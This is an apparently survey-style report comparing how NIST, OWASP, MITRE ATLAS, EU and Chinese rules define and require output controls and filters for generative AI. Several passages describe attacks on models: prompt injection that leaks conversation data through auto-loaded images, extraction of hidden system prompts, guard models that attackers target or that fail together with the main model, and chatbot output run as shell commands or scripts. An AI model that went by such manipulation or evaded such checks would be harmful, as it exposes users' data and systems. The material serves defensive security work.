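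| MG-2.2-004 | Evaluate outputs for biased portrayals and reduce them | Information security, bias |
| MG-3.2-004 | Evaluate problematic content that users report | Human-AI configuration, dangerous content |
| MG-3.2-006 | Monitor outputs in real time for problems related to their origin and alert staff | Information integrity |
| MS-1.1-006 | Monitor whether outputs are equitable across groups | Bias |
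| MS-2.11-002 | Assess fairness, for example by sampling live outputs and counting denigrating ones | Bias, dangerous content |
| MS-2.5-003 | Verify sources and citations in outputs, before and after launch | Confabulation |
| MP-2.3-001 | Compare outputs with known facts | Information integrity |
| MP-2.3-003 | Use fact-checking techniques on outputs | Information integrity |
| MS-2.6-004 | Review outputs for validity and safety, including generated code | Value chain, dangerous content |
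| MS-2.6-005 | Verify that the system can monitor outputs and recover from errors | Confabulation, information integrity, information security |

MG-3.2-005 is the clearest call for a content filter. NIST says the filter can use fixed rules or additional machine learning models to flag problematic inputs and outputs. But it also says the purpose is to prevent the "generation" of bad content, and a system can flag an output only after generating it. An organization could reasonably claim to follow this action by checking only prompts or only answers.

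The risk tags could also mislead an organization that uses them to choose actions. MG-3.2-005, the action on content filters, covers false content, but NIST tags it with neither confabulation nor CBRN. A company worried about weapons information would find MG-2.2-005, on analyzing outputs, and MG-3.1-004, on outputs that reproduce training data. If it looked no further, it could review outputs for dangerous information without installing a filter to block them.

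Most of the other actions concern review, and NIST rarely specifies whether it should happen before or after the user sees the output. Counting denigrating replies in a sample of live traffic, for example, can show how common they are but doesn't protect the people who received them. The working group that advised NIST focused on governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracking where content came from and how it has changed). This may explain why provenance appears so often in the table, even in the action on real-time monitoring.

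The profile covers outputs that go to other software in less detail. NIST suggests reviewing generated code and warns that prompt injection can harm connected systems. But the suggested actions don't include output encoding or validating tool calls against a schema, though the general advice to apply established security practices might cover both.

NIST does not suggest a maximum error rate for filters or specifically ask organizations to measure how often filters make mistakes. Action MS-2.7-005 calls for measuring false positives and false negatives, but for methods of authenticating content, such as watermarks. For filters, the closest advice is to monitor the effectiveness of risk controls (MG-1.3-002) and to regularly review "security and safety guardrails" (MS-2.5-006), a phrase that NIST does not define there. The profile does recognize that unhelpful answers can have negative effects,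 citing research in which people in distress reacted badly to unhelpful replies from chatbots.

It is also unclear who should run the checks. NIST notes that actions relevant to developers may not be relevant to deployers and leaves organizations to decide which apply to them. The tasks listed for MG-3.2-005 include deployment, operation and the work of third parties, which could describe a cloud company, its customer or both. The division of work matters because cloud services have different filtering defaults, so a customer that moved from Azure to Bedrock and assumed its supplier still handled filtering could be left without any.

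Two actions under the govern function do not require developers to filter outputs, though they can look as if they do. In GV-1.4-001, NIST suggests policies and mechanisms to prevent systems from generating child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images or illegal content. In GV-3.2-003, it suggests defining which queries an application should refuse. A developer could address either one through refusal training or checks on prompts. NIST also uses "output controls" loosely elsewhere in the profile, to mean the restrictions that people try to get around with manipulated prompts.

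### Output checks in NIST's taxonomy of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes more sharply between preventing a harmful output and catching one. It is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. It groups defenses against attacks by a system's own users into training, evaluation and deployment stages. Safety training is in the training stage, while output checks are in the deployment stage, under the heading of detecting and terminating harmful interactions.

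These checks use guard models or specially prompted language models, and the system can end the interaction if they detect harm. They can examine the user's input as well as the main model's output, so the category also includes input controls. Vassilev and colleagues describe the checks as an extra layer of assurance alongside other defenses and warn that attackers can target the detector too.

They also warn that the detector and the main model may fail in the same cases. Suppose the main model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 forbidden requests, and the detector misses 1 in 10 harmful answers in tests. If the detector performs equally well on the main model's harmful answers, about 1 forbidden request in 1,000 will succeed. But if both tend to fail on the same requests, the detector could miss nearly all of these answers, and the rate would stay close to 1 in 100. Multiplying the two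 failure rates could therefore make the system look up to ten times safer than it is.

A more specialized output check protects the hidden instructions that a deployer gives its model. The taxonomy cites research in which attacks extracted more than 60% of such prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Because the deployer knows the hidden text, software can compare each reply with it before sending the reply. The software can look for a particular word or phrase, or count the short word sequences that the reply shares with the instructions. Vassilev and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown these defenses to be rigorous.

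The taxonomy includes other measures that involve outputs. One defense runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers, which takes more computation and can make the result worse. Another limits what the system returns along with an answer, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible words. Watermarks can help people trace content after it leaves the system, but according to the taxonomy, no watermarking technique works in all circumstances. The taxonomy lists monitoring separately, with responses such as banning users who appear malicious or fixing a weakness they found.

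The taxonomy's most cautious advice is not to depend on any of these defenses. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that models remained highly vulnerable to malicious prompts despite the growing number of protections. They therefore suggested that developers design systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output when malicious people use it. For example, a developer might give a support chatbot access only to the current customer's records, so that a manipulated answer could not reveal anyone else's. Vassilev's later proof about the limits of guardrails provides a theoretical argument for this caution.

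The same assumption matters when a program uses the model's output, for example to build a command that runs without human supervision. NIST describes a similar danger for SI-10, but here the untrusted text comes from the model.

When discussing misuse, Vassilev and colleagues use another term, "technical restrictions", for the defenses an attacker tries to get around. Their examples are a deployer's instructions to the model and training based on human feedback. Both influence what the model generates but don't check the result. The taxonomy also mentions research on "deterministic guardrails", which would limit the outputs a model can generate.

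### Drafts and recent reports

NIST is also preparing a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It released a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. The draft has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. Controls on a chatbot's outputs would fit best in the first. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the profile could become a benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who accuse a company of careless security. Its wording may therefore matter even to organizations that never formally adopt it.

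The profile was still a draft in August 2026, when NIST published a summary of a January workshop on it. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) say in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* that the discussion will inform the next draft. Participants raised the need for consistent AI terminology and more specific guidance based on risk.

NIST's guidance on the misuse of foundation models, AI 800-1, is also still a draft according to the COSIS project page, which lists it among the documents the overlays will draw on. A separate NIST report from March 2026, AI 800-4, covers monitoring after deployment.

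### Several definitions of an output control

NIST has no single definition of an output control. SI-15 covers any program the organization names and any output that departs from the content the organization expects. The filters in the Generative AI Profile target particular kinds of harmful content and can work on inputs as well as outputs. The profile's phrase "output controls" can also include a model's trained refusals. The detectors in the attack taxonomy check for harmful interactions and can end them.

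The definitions overlap in some cases. If a bank lists its chatbot under SI-15 and specifies that answers must not contain threats, a guard model that blocks threatening answers fits all three documents. A program that checks whether the chatbot's refund requests contain a valid account number and amount fits SI-15 but is not a content filter in the profile's sense. Refusal training fits the profile's loose use of "output controls" but does not meet SI-15, because it does not validate the finished output. A weekly review of logged conversations can follow several of the profile's suggestions, but it happens too late to prevent a bad answer from being displayed, which is one of the purposes of filtering in NIST's explanation of SI-15.

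A supplier's statement that its output controls "follow NIST" means little unless the supplier names the document and the control or action. NIST announced in July 2024 that it would develop a glossary for managing generative AI risks, but participants at its workshop 18 months later were still asking for consistent terms. The overlay for generative AI would be a natural place to settle the terms for security purposes, since it has to connect the attack taxonomy to the controls in SP 800-53. If NIST includes SI-15 in that overlay, it will have to explain what "expected content" means for a system that can answer almost any question.

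## Output controls in security community lists and catalogs

Many software developers take security advice from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance with no legal force. Its list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on large language models is now in its third edition. One of these risks arises when an application passes a model's output to a downstream component, such as a browser or database, and that component executes part of it. This problem is narrower than the one addressed by the content filters in NIST's Generative AI Profile.

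OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the weakness as insufficient validation, cleaning and handling of generated text before it reaches other components. Anyone who can influence a model's prompt can influence its output, so an application that executes the output gives that person "indirect access to additional functionality". For example, if a shop's chatbot sends its replies to a command shell, customers may be able to run commands on the shop's server by chatting with it.

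Running generated text in a shell can allow remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on the company's machine. Running it in a database can allow SQL injection. If the application uses generated text to build a file name, it may open a file outside the intended folder.

### A script tag before and after encoding

Suppose the shop's assistant answers customers on a web page, and one of its replies contains this line:

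```
<script>alert("Hello")</script>
```

If the server inserts the reply into the page unchanged, the customer's browser interprets the script tag as the start of a program and runs that program. A small box opens with the word "Hello", and the customer never sees the line itself. This script is harmless, but the browser treats any script in that position as part of the shop's own site, so a malicious one could read the customer's order history or place orders from the account. Security specialists call this cross-site scripting, or XSS.

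With output encoding, the server sends this instead:

```
&lt;script&gt;alert(&quot;Hello&quot;)&lt;/script&gt;
```

The browser converts the codes back into angle brackets and quotation marks for display, but doesn't treat them as the start of a tag. The customer sees the original line as text, and nothing runs. MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses, describes missing or incorrect encoding as a failure to preserve the intended structure of a message. Without encoding, the sentence the shop meant to display became a program in the page.

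The encoder neutralizes the script without checking whether it is harmful, but it also disables the tags that the assistant uses for bold type or links. A chat window that displays formatting needs a sanitizer instead, which keeps the tags on a short list of harmless ones and removes the rest. Sanitizing is harder to get right than encoding everything.

Checking the customer's question does not replace checking the model's answer. MITRE lists a real case in which a graphical interface for ChatGPT validated what users typed but not what the model returned, which led to cross-site scripting.

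### Commands and data

For databases, OWASP recommends parameterized queries, which send the command and the data separately. The shop's developer might write a fixed command that looks up the delivery status of one order, with a blank for the order number. The model fills in only that blank. If it supplies database code instead of a number, the database treats the code as an order number, finds no match and returns nothing.

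Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, explains why these remedies work. Databases can separate commands from values, and browsers can separate markup from text. A language model has no comparable boundary because it receives its instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one stream of tokens. OWASP's 2026 edition, as Respan reports, acknowledges that prompt injection has no clean equivalent of the parameterized query. Developers therefore cannot enforce this kind of separation inside the model, but they can enforce it after generation.

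Parameterized queries and encoding offer less protection when the model writes the whole command. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an application lets people query a database in ordinary language. A user asks it to delete every table, and the model generates a valid command to do so. There may be no separate data to put in a parameter, and encoding special characters would not change what the command does. OWASP says the query must be scrutinized. For example, a validator could accept only commands that read data, or the developer could give the application a database account without permission to delete.

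OWASP's first remedy for improper output handling is to treat the model like any other user and apply "input validation" to its responses before they reach backend functions. Here, as with NIST's SI-10, the model's output counts as another program's input.

OWASP is less consistent elsewhere. It first attributes the attack in one cross-site scripting scenario to missing output sanitization, but ends by attributing it to insufficient validation of prompts. A developer who followed only the last sentence would mistakenly check the model's input instead of its output.

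### From second place to tenth

OWASP's 2023 list ranked the weakness second, as *LLM02: Insecure Output Handling*. The entry's three remedies were to validate the model's responses, follow OWASP's general verification standard for web applications, and encode output sent to users.

The 2025 edition moved the weakness to fifth place, renamed it Improper Output Handling and added four remedies. Two of them, encoding output for its destination and using parameterized queries, made the earlier advice more specific. The third was a strict Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser to limit, among other things, which scripts it may run. The policy can stop a script that the encoder missed. The fourth was logging and monitoring for unusual patterns in outputs.

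OWASP also added scenarios about marketing emails and generated code. It kept the comparison with a neighboring risk called "Overreliance", although the same edition had renamed that risk "Misinformation".

The current edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, is dated August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Improper Output Handling is now LLM10, the last entry on the list. It fell further than any other risk in the ranking, which combined a community vote with incident records for the first time. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, a company that sells application security tools, attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent, not to any reduction in this one.

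After the move, the 2026 entry still gives the same core advice, which is to use parameterized queries and encoding suited to the destination, according to Eric (2026) in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a practitioner's guide on the Taiwanese technology site iThome. But OWASP also widened the entry in three ways, and ordinary web encoding does little to address any of them.

The first addition concerns terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, and similar panels in programming software. Terminals interpret certain character sequences, called ANSI escape sequences, as instructions to change colors, move the cursor or erase text. A generated reply containing them could hide a warning or otherwise alter what the programmer sees. MITRE has a separate catalog entry for failures to neutralize these sequences. Encoders designed for web pages usually leave them unchanged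 because they have no special meaning in a browser, so a coding assistant that prints to a terminal needs software that removes or disables them.

OWASP also added chat windows and other programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a reply, such as images. Invicti explains that attackers can use this to steal data. The program contacts whatever server the resource's address names, and the address can contain text from the conversation, so information may leak without the user clicking anything. Encoding the whole reply would prevent this but would also block legitimate images. Restricting which servers the program may contact is more practical, and a Content Security Policy can do this for a web page.

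The third addition, according to Respan, is insecure code that programming assistants generate at scale. Encoding, the usual remedy, does not fit here because the developer wants the output to run. OWASP's 2025 scenario on generated code recommends thorough review and verification of any software packages the model suggests. A model can invent a package name, and a developer who searches for it may download malware. Static analysis can help, but it produces false positives and false negatives, which encoding avoids.

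Improper Output Handling ranks tenth, but for some products it could matter more than several of the entries above it. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the risks in three rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final impacts at the center. Improper Output Handling is one of the amplifiers. For example, if a malicious web page manipulates an assistant that summarizes articles, and the application displays the summary as plain text, the user gets a bad summary. If the application also loads any image the summary mentions, the same manipulation could expose the user's conversation.

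### Harmful, confidential and false outputs

According to Respan's summary, OWASP's Improper Output Handling entry covers unsafe use of an output, while incorrect output belongs under Misinformation and validation of model inputs belongs under Prompt Injection. A company that wants to control everything its model generates therefore has to consult several entries, and their numbers have changed with each edition.

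| Problem with the output | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another program handles it unsafely | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM05 Improper Output Handling | LLM10 Improper Output Handling |
| It reveals confidential data | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| It reveals hidden instructions | No separate entry | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |
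| It is false, and a person or program relies on it | LLM09 Overreliance | LLM09 Misinformation | LLM07 Misinformation |
| It triggers a damaging action | LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM06 Excessive Agency | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
| It is hateful, violent or otherwise harmful to readers | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry |

A supplier that claims to "cover LLM02" could mean that it encodes outputs if the document is from 2024, or that it redacts personal data if the document is from 2026. Old references may also persist because OWASP was slow to update its website. Eric found that on August 12, 2026, the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

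OWASP's ten risks have no separate entry for harmful content, the main target of most guard models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 edition mentions bias and other harmful content among the possible effects of prompt injection. That makes sense for a list about application security, but a model can also insult a customer or encourage self-harm when nobody has manipulated it. A deployer that used the list as its only checklist might never install a moderation filter.

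According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 edition now counts tool-call arguments, reasoning traces, retrieved passages, logs and even response times as channels through which confidential data can escape. OWASP advises applying the same classification and redaction rules to each channel as to the visible answer. Bedrock's filters alone would not meet this standard because they don't fully cover reasoning text and logs.

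Some defenses in NIST's attack taxonomy try to catch leaks of a deployer's hidden instructions by comparing each reply with them. OWASP instead advises developers to assume that outsiders will discover the instructions. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, developers should keep passwords and other secrets out of the instructions and should not rely on them as the only control on who may do what. If a leak reveals nothing valuable, it matters much less whether an output filter misses it.

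OWASP considers false content dangerous when it is credible enough to influence a decision, an automated process or an agent's action. Two of the recommended remedies, according to Infosecurity Magazine, are to base outputs on authoritative, current sources and to verify claims before acting on them. Encoding the output does not help, because it does not affect whether the content is true. In an example from Invicti, a programming assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer loses three hours to it. The report could pass every format check even though the flaw does not exist.

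Excessive Agency concerns the actions a model's output can trigger. OWASP attributes the risk to systems with more functions, permissions or independence than they need. According to Respan, the recommended mitigations include sending privileged calls through a policy engine with fixed rules, which rechecks their intent and arguments at execution. Such an engine is an output control because it examines what the model generated and can block it. However, OWASP lists it under a different risk from the encoder that examines the same model's text.

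The boundary is less clear for agents. OWASP's LLM list covers models used as application components, while a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers models that act through tools and memory. Invicti and Respan report that OWASP wants developers to read the two lists together. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received a donated specification, the Agent Control Standard, meant to extend its guidance toward enforcement at runtime.

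### Four mitigations in MITRE ATLAS

OWASP's 2026 edition maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is organized around what attackers do and pairs their techniques with mitigations. Four of the mitigations involve model outputs or are meant to shape them.

| Mitigation | What it involves | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
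| Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) | Filters, rules or models that assess prompts and responses | Before or after generation |
| Generative AI Guidelines (AML.M0021) | Instructions about what the model should and should not produce | Before generation |
| Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components (AML.M0033) | Checks on data that passes to and from an agent's tools and data sources | Before or after a tool runs |
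| Passive AI Output Obfuscation (AML.M0002) | Less detailed outputs, such as rounded confidence scores | After generation |

MITRE places guardrails (AML.M0020) between the model and the output that the user receives, but describes their purpose as preventing undesired inputs as well as undesired outputs. A filter in that position could withhold the answer to a forbidden question, but only after the model had processed the question. To keep the question from reaching the model, a deployer needs a separate check in front of it. AML.M0020 is therefore best understood as a family of input and output controls, despite the single location in its description.

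The guidelines in AML.M0021 are meant to affect outputs, but they are not an output control. Suppose a shop does not want its assistant to offer refunds above $50. Under AML.M0021, the developer writes that limit into the model's instructions, which the model may not follow. Under AML.M0020, a filter checks the finished reply and blocks it if it promises an $80 refund. If the assistant can issue refunds itself, a validator under AML.M0033 rejects any refund request above $50 before it reaches the payment system. The three measures work well together because the second and third can each catch a failure of the one before.

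AML.M0033 comes closest to OWASP's entry on improper output handling. It covers data formats, leaks of sensitive information and the removal of unsafe code as data moves between an agent and its tools. It also applies to what a tool returns, where it is an input control for the model.

Passive output obfuscation, unlike the other three, is meant to keep attackers from using a model's exact scores to copy the model or refine an attack on it. For example, a bank's fraud detector might return "likely fraud" instead of a probability of 0.9731. This changes every output after generation, so it is an output control in the broad sense, but it does not check whether a particular output is harmful and would not stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice. It also gives honest users less detail.

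MITRE's *SAFE-AI* report maps the ATLAS threats to each part of an AI system they affect, including its environment, platform, model and data, and to the controls in NIST's SP 800-53, which organizations already use. An assessor can then examine a familiar control with the AI threat in mind, instead of starting a separate security program for AI. NIST is using a similar method for its overlays. The mapping shows which controls are relevant to a threat, but the organization still has to decide what a check such as output filtering should look for.

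OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, NIST's documents and the EU AI Act. Such a map can help a company find gaps in its coverage, but it can also make controls look more alike than they are, because two documents can point to the same entry for different reasons.

### Output validation in other catalogs

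Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) pairs a risk called insecure model output with a control called output validation and sanitization. The control blocks, neutralizes or cleans insecure output before it reaches an application, extension or user. This is broader than OWASP's entry because the recipient can be a person as well as a program, and the same control can cover both a malicious script and a leaked address.

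The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025 with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Its application security controls include both input and output validation. The matrix also lists who is responsible for a control, such as the cloud company, the model provider or the business that builds the application. NIST's Generative AI Profile leaves much of this division of responsibility to the organizations involved.

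The OWASP AI Exchange is a separate AI security project from the one that publishes the OWASP Top 10. Its *AI Security Overview* traces the project to a guide that Rob van der Veer, a specialist in software security standards, started in 2022. The Exchange has separate controls for encoding a model's output and for handling sensitive output. It also has a control for obscuring confidence scores, the same idea as AML.M0002.

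OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard turns such advice into statements that a tester can verify. Its chapter on model behavior brings together output format, hallucinations, and filtering for safety and privacy, which the Top 10 either spreads across several entries or leaves out. Developers can easily confuse this standard with the older Application Security Verification Standard, which covers web applications in general. The Improper Output Handling entry cites the older standard for instructions on validation and encoding.

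FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, also writes requirements for testing. Its Common Cloud Controls include CCC.GenAI.CN01 for inputs to generative AI and CCC.GenAI.CN02 for outputs. Each requirement in the output control uses the word "MUST", so an assessor can mark it as met or not met. OWASP's advice to implement "robust" monitoring is difficult to assess this way, because two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a bank's monitoring qualifies.

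FINOS has separate controls for inputs (CN01) and outputs (CN02) but maps both to AML.M0020, the MITRE ATLAS entry on guardrails. The mapping is reasonable because MITRE's description includes both. However, a bank could satisfy CN01, report that it has implemented a control mapped to AML.M0020, and still send every answer to its customers unchecked. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank checks its outputs has to ask about CN02 specifically.

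## Output controls in laws, codes and international standards

OWASP and MITRE guidance is voluntary, but the European Union and China now have binding rules that affect what generative AI produces. The EU requires providers of the most advanced models to keep certain large-scale risks at an acceptable level, but largely lets them choose the safeguards. China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to stop and remove illegal content, and a national standard adds pass rates for a model's answers.

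### Filtering in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the details on controlling a model's outputs are in a voluntary companion, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). General-purpose models, which include most large language models, can handle a wide range of tasks. Signing the Code gives providers a ready-made way to comply with the Act. They may also show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The *Overview* says the European Commission will begin enforcement on August 2, 2026, including requests for information and model recalls.

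The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full the part of the Code that mentions output filters. Under Measure 5.1, signatories implement safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The second of eight examples is "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs", and the third is changing the model's behavior, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests.

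The Code therefore separates output filters from refusal training more clearly than NIST's Generative AI Profile does. But it lists input filters, output filters and monitoring as a single item, joined by "and/or", so a signatory could filter only prompts. The list gives only examples, so a signatory could even use no filters if its other mitigations were good enough.

Few companies have to make that choice. The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. The chapter does not cover systems that other companies build with these models, such as a shop's chatbot. Providers should still consider the software around the model, as far as they can foresee it, because it can affect whether a safeguard works. For example, a filter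 in the provider's own app does not apply when people use the same model through another company's product.

Measure 5.1 also requires signatories to take account of how they release a model. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers can check every answer. If the provider publishes the model for download, users can run it without the filter, so the provider needs safeguards that still work outside its control. Another example in the Code is to delay the downloadable version.

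The Code has stricter requirements for evidence. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, a report describing every safety mitigation, how it satisfies Measure 5.1 and its limitations. The report also compares the model's risks with mitigations in place to its risks when testers draw out its full capabilities. This comparison can show how much the mitigations reduce the risks, but it may not separate the effect of an output filter from that of refusal training.

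Signatories must also allow a safety margin in case someone circumvents or disables a mitigation. They give independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. These requirements don't set a maximum error rate, so the AI Office has to judge whether a filter is "sufficiently robust". A signatory can send its report through a secure channel, so a business buying access to the model may never see the evidence.

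### Outputs that infringe copyright

The Code's copyright chapter applies to signatories whether or not their models carry systemic risk. The central commitment of its Measure 1.4, as quoted by COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain, is to implement "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". The phrase "in an infringing manner" matters because a short quotation from a novel can be lawful. A filter can measure how closely an answer matches a book, but the match alone does not show whether the copying is illegal.

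The second draft asked signatories to make best efforts to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples so closely that it can repeat them. Because this requirement applied to training, a provider whose model had memorized a song could have blocked the lyrics at the output and still fallen short. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) welcomed the third draft's switch to "reasonable efforts" against infringing output because it no longer prescribed how to prevent it. The final version also lets providers choose their method, and COMMUNIA notes that it contains no measure aimed at memorization inside the model.

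The final wording still leaves it unclear whether output filters count. The Code refers to preventing models from "generating" infringing outputs, while Microsoft's check for copied lyrics and code acts on text that the model has already generated. Read literally, the wording does not cover such a check. But the measure's stated purpose is to reduce the risk that a downstream system produces infringing output, and a filter in that system does this. The signatories seem to take the broader view. Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions* reports that they have compared measures at several stages, including data selection, training and deployment.

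The second half of Measure 1.4 relies on users to comply and does not involve changing or checking outputs. Signatories prohibit copyright infringement in their acceptable use policies. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, providers of open-source models instead alert users to the prohibition in the model's documentation.

### China's duty to stop and remove

China's main rules on generated content are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government agencies issued in July 2023. The measures have been in force since August 15, 2023, and bind companies that provide generative AI to the public in mainland China. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the Interim Measures govern these services directly, while supporting technical documents add more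 specific requirements.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly take steps such as stopping its generation or transmission and removing it. The provider must also correct the cause, for example by training the model further, and report the matter to the authorities. If a chatbot produced an illegal text and a user posted it on a page that the provider hosts, the provider would have to take down the page, stop the chatbot from repeating the text and correct the model.

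This duty begins with discovery, so it does not expressly require providers to check every answer before delivery. However, Article 9 makes providers responsible for the content as its producers, so a company that waits for complaints takes a legal risk with each unchecked answer. That risk is a strong reason to install a filter.

### The pass rates in GB/T 45654-2025

The clearest numerical requirement on outputs is in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" means it is recommended rather than mandatory, but it supports the filing, registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, so a company that needs to register such a service has good reason to meet it.

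An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight involve political and other prohibited content, such as incitement to subvert state power, promotion of violence and obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest include disclosure of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and, for services such as medical information, serious inaccuracy. The list is much broader than the categories in most guard models, and it combines state censorship, consumer protection and factual reliability in one score.

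| What the test measures | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for manual checks and 1,000 for technical checks | At least 90% of answers |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

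The 90% figure is in the main text of the standard, while the question banks, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods, which makes them less binding. Technical checks can use keywords or a classifier. The model has to reach 90% in both the manual and the technical check, so a lenient classifier cannot make up for a poor result from human reviewers.

The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces directly, before any further processing, so an output filter cannot improve the score. Suppose 15% of a model's test answers are unacceptable, but a filter catches nine in ten of them. The model would fail, even though only 1.5% of all its answers would reach users with a listed risk. Another model with 10% unacceptable answers and no filter would pass this part of the test, although all of those answers would reach users.

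There is a case for testing the model without its filters, because a filter can fail or a deployer may switch it off, and a safer model would still offer some protection. But the resulting score is a poor measure of what reaches the public. To measure that, a regulator would need a second test on the finished service with its filters running.

A single average can also hide a serious weakness. The question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but at least 20 for each of the others. In a bank of 2,000, a privacy category with 20 questions would contribute about 10 to a random sample of 1,000. A model could fail all of them and lose only about one percentage point.

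The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals stops a model from passing by refusing everything. In a sample of 300 questions that it should answer, a model may refuse no more than 15. The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. Its bank of answerable questions covers sensitive subjects, including China's political system, beliefs, ethnicity, history and heroes, so a model that declines anything mentioning these subjects would fail.

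This limit is close to a maximum false positive rate, which neither NIST's profile nor the EU Code sets. However, the limit applies to the model's refusals, not to the errors of a filter that acts afterwards. A service could pass because its model stays within the limit, even if its output filter blocks a large share of good answers.

The standard requires providers of online services to check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means, and to set rules for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter illegal material. It also requires staff to monitor the service but does not specify a check on each answer before delivery. If the model runs on the user's own device, however, a security module must review generated content with technologies such as keyword libraries, keep logs and receive regular updates when the device is online. This makes sense because answers from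 such a model need not pass through the provider's servers.

The reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. Frequent updates help the library cover new terms, but keyword matching alone cannot distinguish a historical account of extremism from promotion of it. The standard also does not set a maximum error rate for on-device review.

It is uncertain how strictly companies will follow the standard. In a note on the standard's English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Several of those companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard. They contributed practical knowledge of how models work, but also had a say in the thresholds they would have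 to meet.

### Labels on generated content

Labeling is an output control in the broad sense but not a filter, because it marks outputs regardless of whether they are harmful. A photograph of a fictional politician gets the same label whether it is a harmless joke or part of a fraud.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that they are artificial. The duty is binding and applies to many more companies than the Code's safety chapter. Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty starts on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed more time for systems already on the market. Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes.

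The EU says a mark should be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, among other qualities, but does not specify a method. The feasibility limit is important because NIST found that no watermarking technique works in all circumstances. Cropping an image or taking a screenshot of it may remove its mark, and plain text has little room for one.

China is more specific about how to label AI output. Its labeling measures, binding since September 1, 2025, distinguish labels that people can see or hear from labels in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out how to apply both kinds. GB/T 45654-2025 only requires generated images, videos and other content to comply with the national rules. For the safety of answers, China prescribes a result rather than a technique.

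### Australia's ten guardrails

The Australian government for a time used "guardrail" as the official name for a duty of an organization. Its Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 had ten guardrails, set out in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*. The first is to "establish, implement and publish an accountability process", which includes naming an overall owner for the organization's use of AI. The ninth is to keep records so that outsiders can assess compliance. Others concern risk management, data governance, ways for people to challenge decisions, and consultation with those a system affects.

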